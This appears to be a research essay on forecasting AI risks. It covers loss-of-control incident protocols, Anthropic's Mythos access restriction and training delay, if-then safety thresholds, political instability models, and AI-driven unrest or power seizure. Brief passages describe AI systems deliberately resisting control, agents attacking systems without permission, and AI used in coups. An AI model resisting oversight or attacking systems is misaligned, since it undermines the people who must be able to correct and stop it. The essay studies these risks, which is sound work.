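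Officials also have good reasons to be cautious about warnings. Tshilidzi Marwala points out in United Nations University's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* that a warning can stigmatise a country or justify an intervention. A public warning might also help cause the conflict it predicts, for example if it drove away investors and unemployment then led to unrest.

### The same gap in AI

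*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found a similar gap for loss of control. Experts had not agreed on the best warning signs, and companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a problem. Nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. IST's later warning scale does not set a response for each level either. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly.

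The right protocol may depend on the cause. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases where an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For a system that resists, he recommends graduated steps that people authorise and verify, because the system would adapt to each step.

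This division is sensible if responders know which kind of incident they face, but Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. Anthropic's first explanation of its models' breaches, which it later withdrew, shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. In the first hours of an incident, the safer default is probably to trip the circuit breaker and investigate the cause afterwards.

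### Was the Mythos warning exaggerated?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, warned that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected these abilities to spread before long, perhaps to developers who would not deploy them safely. It limited access to its model Mythos Preview to more than 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It also gave them up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

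Sceptics soon called the warning exaggerated. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking tests, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had published a video about Mythos within days of the announcement, was accused of being too alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he said he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated Mythos's abilities.

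The most thorough answer is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence. The research group combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some comparisons that made the two models look equal had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

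These benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Disclosures of serious flaws by 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but these organisations were also spending far more on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which ones were serious and raising fewer false alarms.

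The UK AI Security Institute tested the model directly. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The exploitation part of Anthropic's warning was therefore well founded. That does not show that the restriction prevented any attacks, but it does suggest how much time the restriction could have given defenders. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, a model exactly on the trend would match it in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 given the uncertainty. Anthropic could not keep the ability from spreading after that.

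### What a six-week delay delays

The warning behind the training delay was broader. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that AI companies should slow down because AI was accelerating its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and he thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

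On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

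Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The project's changing timelines show how uncertain such models are.

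Other measures would have larger effects. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, and Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's model to these waiting periods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two members of the project, proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research.

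| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
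| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | about a year | Rapid, self-sustaining AI progress | Larsen and Dean |

All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The waiting periods have larger effects partly because companies would apply them repeatedly, while the pretraining delay happens once.

The two-to-three-day figure also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to give Anthropic time to work on security and alignment. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1%. Postponing that risk by two and a half days avoids about 0.007 percentage points of it. If six weeks of work on security and alignment reduced the risk by a tenth, it would avoid 0.1 percentage points in the first year alone, about 15 times as much. These numbers are invented, but they show that the delay's value depends mostly on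 what Anthropic achieves during it.

### What could show that either step prevented harm?

The best time to collect evidence is before the decision. In March, Anthropic could have asked independent forecasters how likely a major AI-enabled cyberattack would be if it released Mythos Preview to everyone, and how likely if it restricted access. It would have needed to show them the test results first. Otherwise, they might have thought an attack more likely under restricted access, because Anthropic would be more likely to restrict a model that had done alarmingly well in tests.

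Only one of the two forecasts can be tested. If Anthropic restricts the model, nobody learns whether the forecast for open release was accurate. Forecasters could build a record on similar questions where companies chose differently, but there are few such cases.

A company could use a lottery to estimate the effect of access without releasing a dangerous model to the public. If more organisations of a similar kind want access than the company can support at once, it could draw lots to decide who gets the model first, then compare the number of successful attacks on the early and late groups. Comparing Anthropic's first partners with everyone else would reveal little about the effect of access, because Anthropic chose those partners for the importance of their software.

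Another approach is to look at similar models that other companies released with fewer limits. GPT-5.5 is the obvious candidate, but its launch without a catastrophe is weak evidence, because a launch with a 20% chance of causing one would still cause none 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 was also less far ahead of the trend, and a fair comparison would have to account for any safeguards OpenAI used. A later model with the same abilities as Mythos Preview and no restrictions would be a closer match. But defenders would have fixed many of the flaws by then, so the absence of a catastrophe could itself be a result of restricting Mythos Preview.

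Near misses would be more informative, just as the border dispute was in Macedonia. Investigators could take the flaws that Anthropic's partners fixed and check whether attackers later tried to exploit them on computers that lacked the fix. Each attempt would show that the fix protected those who installed it, although some attempts would happen only because attackers had learned about the flaw from the published fix. The clearest cases are flaws that attackers had discovered before anyone published a fix.

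To find out whether the training delay prevented a theft, investigators could look for attempts to steal the model's weights. If the new security blocked an attack, they could repeat it against a copy of the old setup to see whether it would have succeeded. Even without a real attack, testers could try to break into the November and January versions of the setup and compare the results. Outsiders should run these checks, because Anthropic has an interest in showing that its caution worked. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees', and they would be well placed to do this.

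Forecasters can also score their predictions of precursors that the response does not affect. Suppose the 30% warning came from a 60% chance that attackers would obtain a capable enough model and a 50% chance that they would then cause a disaster. If better defences halve the chance that attackers with a model cause a disaster, disasters will follow only 15% of the warnings, but attackers should still obtain the models about 60% of the time. The forecaster can therefore still show good calibration on that part of the warning.

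Amodei's September warning could be divided in the same way. Between March and September 2027, testers could check whether a swarm of current agents could take over a sealed copy of a large network. They could separately measure how often agents tried to attack systems without permission. If the agents could take over the network but no longer tried to attack systems without permission, that would be consistent with the warning having been right and the safety work having helped. If they still could not take it over by the end of September, at least the date would have been wrong.

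The public evidence does not yet show that either step prevented a catastrophe. The case for the Mythos restriction is stronger, because Anthropic's partners fixed flaws that outsiders can count and examine. The delay is due to end in January, so it is too early to assess its results.

### Thresholds with a response attached

Agreeing on the response before the warning arrives can narrow the warning-response gap. Anthropic (2026) describes its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. The warning also concerns what the model can do rather than whether disaster follows, so it does not look false when the safeguards work.

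Anthropic carried out part of this plan. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests about weapons. But it found the thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Yet the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution in such cases, but it says its uncertainty weakened its case for asking others to act.

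Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had made a more demanding commitment, to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its main reason was that rivals would overtake it if it stopped alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk.

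Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. They add that an expensive response gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. This is a general problem when the same organisation issues the warning and pays for the response, and it is a strong argument for letting someone else decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

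Anthropic's thresholds do not appear to have prompted either of its two cautious steps in 2026. Its February policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, yet six weeks later the company restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, it delayed training. These decisions show that a company can respond without a binding rule. But Amodei said only that the next model required "a higher standard of alignment and security". Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic has met that standard when training starts.

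The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives thresholds a more formal role. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign it agree to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. They sort risks into tiers and allow a safety margin. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says they must take corrective action immediately if a risk is unacceptable.

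The code also calls for forecasts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, has developers define at least one tier beyond their models' current abilities and estimate when their models may reach higher tiers. In its hacking example, a model reaches the tier when it can succeed half the time on problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must improve its protection against theft before developing such a model. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities and monitor for misuse.

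A developer can't meet that last requirement without a forecast, because it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. If better security takes nine months to build, the developer has to start when there is a serious chance of reaching the tier within nine months. A developer relying on the biosecurity panel, whose date for the virology test was at least five years off, would have started far too late. A wide range of dates would therefore be more useful than a single best guess.

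Forecasts about tiers are also relatively easy to score. If companies give date ranges that they consider 80% likely, they should reach the tier within the range about eight times in ten. They would also need to state their planned training schedule, since a company that delays a model may reach the tier later than it predicted.

### Can a forecast speed up a race?

A warning can also make the event it predicts more likely. If a company hears that a rival is about to build a much more powerful AI, it may spend less time on safety to keep up. Suppose a mistaken forecast convinces company A that company B will finish four months sooner than B plans. Each company brings its own schedule forward by half of whatever change it expects from the other. A moves by two months, B responds by moving one, A moves another half month, and so on. In the end, A finishes about 2.7 months sooner and B about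 1.3. A third of the predicted change in B's schedule has come true, so the forecaster looks more accurate than they were.

People inside the industry describe pressures of this kind. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead "also accelerates the field", though he believes that it can raise safety standards too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence induces others to race. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, who also wrote about METR's review.)

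This is good evidence that companies respond to their rivals, but it does not isolate the effect of forecasts. A company can see its competitors' products and spending without reading anyone's predictions. Forecasts of rapid progress can also have the opposite effect. The 1,386 employees cited the possibility that companies were close to automating AI research when they asked for tools to slow development.

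Researchers could test the effect by showing planners at AI companies randomly chosen forecasts and asking how each forecast would change their schedules. The planners might not do what they say, but their answers would show whether a forecast mainly prompts people to hurry or to prepare.

Until someone has better evidence, companies could give their estimates for reaching each risk tier to a regulator in confidence and publish them a year or two later. The regulator would have time to prepare, outsiders could eventually check the forecasts, and rivals would not know of a date to beat. The safeguards required at each tier should be public from the start, because publishing them helps other developers prepare without revealing how soon anyone expects to need them.

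## Political instability models and unrest caused by AI

Coups, civil wars and mass protests are familiar events, so forecasters can start from existing models of political instability even if AI becomes a new contributing cause. But the record of these models shows that one can work well for years and then become less accurate when the causes of instability change.

### A model with four variables

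The US Central Intelligence Agency funded a group of academics, the Political Instability Task Force, to forecast which countries were likely to become unstable. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. These included civil wars that killed at least 1,000 people, genocides, collapses of central government and sharp moves from democracy towards dictatorship.

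Such episodes began in only 1.9% of country-years, so the researchers borrowed the case-control method that doctors use to study rare diseases. For each country where instability began, they randomly chose three countries in the same region that had stayed stable, and compared all four using data from two years before the onset. For example, if an African country became unstable in 1969, they compared its 1967 data with 1967 data from three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971. Matching by region and year kept the model from relying on regional differences, such as Africa having more instability than Europe. The final sample had 117 onsets and 351 controls.

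After testing dozens of variables, they kept four:

- Regime type, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy. The riskiest was a partial democracy with factionalism, where rival blocs compete for power and refuse to compromise. Its odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy.
- Infant mortality. The odds were nearly seven times higher for a country at the 75th percentile than for one at the 25th.
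- Major armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, which multiplied the odds by 22, though the estimate is very uncertain.
- State-led discrimination against a minority, which roughly doubled the odds.

The model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 82% of the controls. A quarter of the cases in that sample were onsets, and about 60% of the model's alarms were correct. Onsets are much rarer among all countries in a given year. Goldstone and colleagues ranked every eligible country each year from 1995 to 2004 and treated the top fifth as alarms. They caught 18 of 21 onsets but raised 233 false alarms, so only 7% of the alarms were correct. The ranking was still useful, because an onset was about 24 times as likely in a flagged country as in an unflagged one.

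This test was not fully independent. The researchers set the weights for each year's forecast using only earlier data, but they had chosen the four variables after examining data up to 2003. Four onsets that they identified only afterwards provide a more independent test, and the model flagged three of them.

### What happened in later years

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's predictive power varied greatly over time. It peaked in 1995 to 2004, the years of the original test, and was relatively poor in the more recent period.

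Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings alone did not explain the model's decline in performance, even though the uprisings broke out in autocracies and the model gives full autocracies the lowest risk of any regime type. They found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict, and concluded that the drivers of instability change over time.

The model may also have looked more accurate than it was from 1995 to 2004 because the chosen variables happened to suit those years. That would explain part of the later drop even if the causes of instability had stayed the same. In either case, 80% accuracy in one period doesn't guarantee similar accuracy in the next.

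### How a new cause defeats an old model

Political instability models learn which measurements correlated with past instability. Some of these measurements are stand-ins for the real causes. Infant mortality, for instance, probably predicts instability mainly because it is high where people are poor and governments are weak. AI could ruin the prospects of many young people in a rich country without affecting infant mortality, and the model would still rate the country as safe.

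Suppose that AI raises the yearly risk of instability from 0.3% to 2% in 30 countries that the model rates as safe. Over ten years this would cause about five extra onsets, and the model would miss all of them. If it still caught 18 of the other 21 onsets, its catch rate would fall from 86% to 69%. The change would be hard to notice quickly, because after two years at the higher risk there would still be a 30% chance that none of the 30 countries had become unstable.

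Refitting the model every year would not solve this, because the model can only learn from onsets of instability that have already happened. Forecasters could look for the problem sooner by working out the steps through which AI might cause instability and checking whether each one is happening.

### Job loss among the young

The most widely discussed pathway has five steps:

1. Employers hire fewer young people for work that AI can do.
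2. Those people don't find comparable work elsewhere.
3. They see this as an injustice and blame someone for it.
4. Elections, courts and unions seem to offer them no remedy.
5. Protests turn violent, and the government is too divided to contain or satisfy them.

There is reasonable evidence for the first step. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Since November 2022, young people's employment had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and risen by about 10% in the others, and

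0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in other jobs. Most of the change came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject AI as the explanation. They were responding to an earlier version of the study, and the gap has widened since, but that does not show what caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. However, the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, which supports AI as an explanation.

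French evidence is similar but milder. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by the Banque de France, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment has not changed noticeably more at firms that use AI intensively than at other firms.

The second step is much less certain. In the American payroll sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2% below its November 2022 level, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses. According to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

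The later steps depend on politics. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that AI creates an "accountability gap" in which someone can lose a job or a benefit because of an automated system, without any one person having decided it. The victim may then turn on a visible target, such as an executive or a data centre. The article acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances and fewer than a handful have allegedly acted on them violently, so it treats grievance as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of violence.

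Goldstone and colleagues argue that most countries contain people with grievances, but that a united and competent government can defeat any insurgency. The share of young people in the population, economic growth and income inequality added nothing useful to their model. None of these variables measures whether educated young people can find work, so the result weakens the case for this pathway but does not refute it.

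### Protests against data centres

Organised opposition to AI in the United States has so far focused on data centres and their use of power, water and land. ACLED, which records protests and political violence, counted close to 75 demonstrations against data centres in the first four months of 2026 (*United States and Canada Overview*, 2026). More than 40% took place in April, when they made up about 4% of all American demonstrations. On 18 July, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states (Reuters, *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*, 2026).

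Opponents of data centres have also had results through ordinary politics. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* reports that one project found they disrupted as many developments in those three months as in all of 2025. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed all four incumbent council members after a data centre was approved. More local votes against data centres followed in November.

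These votes and demonstrations are peaceful politics, not instability, and they may even reduce the risk of violence. *Beyond Misuse* argues that people with a grievance are more likely to turn violent when they see no legitimate way to get redress. Residents who can vote out their town council have a legitimate way. The risk of violence could rise instead if state or national governments overruled the local votes.

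On 6 April someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Four days later, a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Investigators say he had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Neither attack appears to have been about jobs, so they are poor evidence for the first pathway. Both were also far less violent than the events the instability model was built to forecast.

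### AI-assisted seizure of power

A second pathway does not require mass grievance. Anyone who seizes power normally depends on soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

AI could make a coup easier by reducing the number of people whose cooperation it requires. A government might first give AI systems work that soldiers and officials now do, such as surveillance, operating weapons and running the administration. A small group could then gain control of those systems, either through its official position or by secretly altering them. If the group ignored a court or canceled an election, fewer people would be able to stop it by refusing to cooperate. This scenario is hypothetical, and it assumes AI reliable enough to replace many of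 those soldiers and officials.

The instability model covers part of this pathway, because it counts a coup against a democracy as an "adverse regime change" even if nobody dies. It classified about 88% of such changes correctly. Its predictions relied mostly on regime type, and factional partial democracies again had by far the highest risk. The model would probably miss a seizure of power in a full democracy.

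A slow seizure of power might not count as a loss of democracy. The usual test is a fall of at least six points within three years on a 21-point scale, so a country that lost one point a year for ten years would never meet it. If the new rulers then used AI to watch and suppress their opponents, the model would classify the country as a full autocracy and give it a low risk of further instability. That forecast might be correct, but it would not reflect the harm to the people living there.

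The table shows which existing indicators would probably respond to each pathway.

| Indicator | Job loss among the young | AI-assisted seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Regime type and factionalism | Late, if hostile blocs form around the issue | Factionalism perhaps beforehand; regime type only once power has changed hands |
| Infant mortality | No | No |
| Conflict in neighbouring countries | No | No |
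| State-led discrimination | Not directly | Perhaps afterwards |
| Unemployment, as used in the EU's structural index | Yes, if the young find no other work | No |
| Number of protests | Probably | Perhaps only afterwards |

Better indicators for the first pathway would include the hiring of young people and how long graduates take to find work. For the second, a legislature could track how many people must agree before an AI system carries out a military or police order, who can change the system's instructions, and whether courts can inspect its records.

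### Existing forecasts of unrest

In *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025), the risk intelligence company RANE judged it very likely that AI would inflame extremist ideologies and lead to violence "in the coming years". The attacks of April 2026 are consistent with this forecast, but almost any later incident would be, because RANE gave no numerical probability or deadline and noted that a few low-level attacks had already happened.

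ACLED's *United States and Canada* page makes the more modest forecast that demonstrations over data centres would probably increase before the November elections. Anyone with protest counts can check this, but it doesn't depend on a theory of AI-driven unrest, since extending the spring's trend would have produced the same prediction.

General unrest indices don't separate out AI. Verisk Maplecroft's *Escalating unrest, polarisation, economic woes set stage for disruptive 2026* forecast more disruptive unrest worldwide than in 2025, citing causes such as economic volatility and inequality. Verisk's *SRCC in 2026*, written for insurers, ranks the United States fifth for the risk of damaging unrest, at a level similar to early 2020, and emphasises political polarisation. If serious unrest followed, the high ranking would look justified whether or not AI had contributed.

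### How much of the unrest would be due to AI?

To estimate AI's share, researchers need to know how much unrest there would have been without it. They could compare regions whose workers were more and less exposed to AI before ChatGPT's release:

change in protests = *a* + *b* × AI exposure + effects of other causes + error.

Suppose protests rise from 10 to 16 a year in regions highly exposed to AI and from 10 to 14 in otherwise similar regions with little exposure. The comparison attributes two of the six extra protests in the highly exposed regions, or a third of the rise, to AI.

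Comparing unrest in regions with more and less exposure to AI can isolate AI's effect only if unrest in both would otherwise have changed in the same way. American payroll data give a reason to doubt that, since employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT. The comparison could also understate AI's share of the unrest, because news of job losses in one city may lead to protests even in regions with little exposure.

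Asking protesters about their motives would help, but people can be wrong about why they lost their jobs. DG Trésor notes that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for layoffs they make for other reasons. Workers might then riot over AI when weak demand caused the layoffs. Others might blame immigrants for job losses that AI caused. Researchers should therefore measure AI's economic effects separately from what people blame, and count unrest as economically driven by AI only when there is evidence of those effects.

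### Can anyone test an AI-exposure variable yet?

Forecasters can already add AI exposure to a country risk model, but there are too few onsets of instability to test whether it improves the forecasts. A model with a two-year lead would use exposure in 2023 and 2024 to predict onsets in 2025 and 2026. At the 1995 to 2004 rate of about two a year, there would be roughly four onsets worldwide in those two years.

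If half of all countries were highly exposed to AI and exposure doubled their risk of instability, two-thirds of onsets would occur in those countries, instead of half. Researchers would need about 68 onsets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, which would take more than 30 years. Even if exposure tripled the risk, they would need about 29 onsets, or 14 years. It would probably take longer in practice, because the countries most exposed to AI tend to be rich ones where instability is rare.

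Protests are common enough to allow a much faster test. Before 2027, researchers could publish two forecasts of that year's protests in every American county, one based only on past protests and one that also uses AI exposure. By early 2028, they would know whether including AI exposure made the forecast more accurate.

Even a good result would be of little help in predicting coups or civil war. When Goldstone and colleagues added measures of protest and violence to their model, its accuracy did not significantly improve. Factionalism was the stronger warning sign. Opposition to data centres does not yet follow party lines neatly. For example, a former leader of the conservative Tea Party movement co-founded the group behind the July protests. Regular surveys could show whether that changes and AI becomes an issue on which rival parties refuse to compromise.
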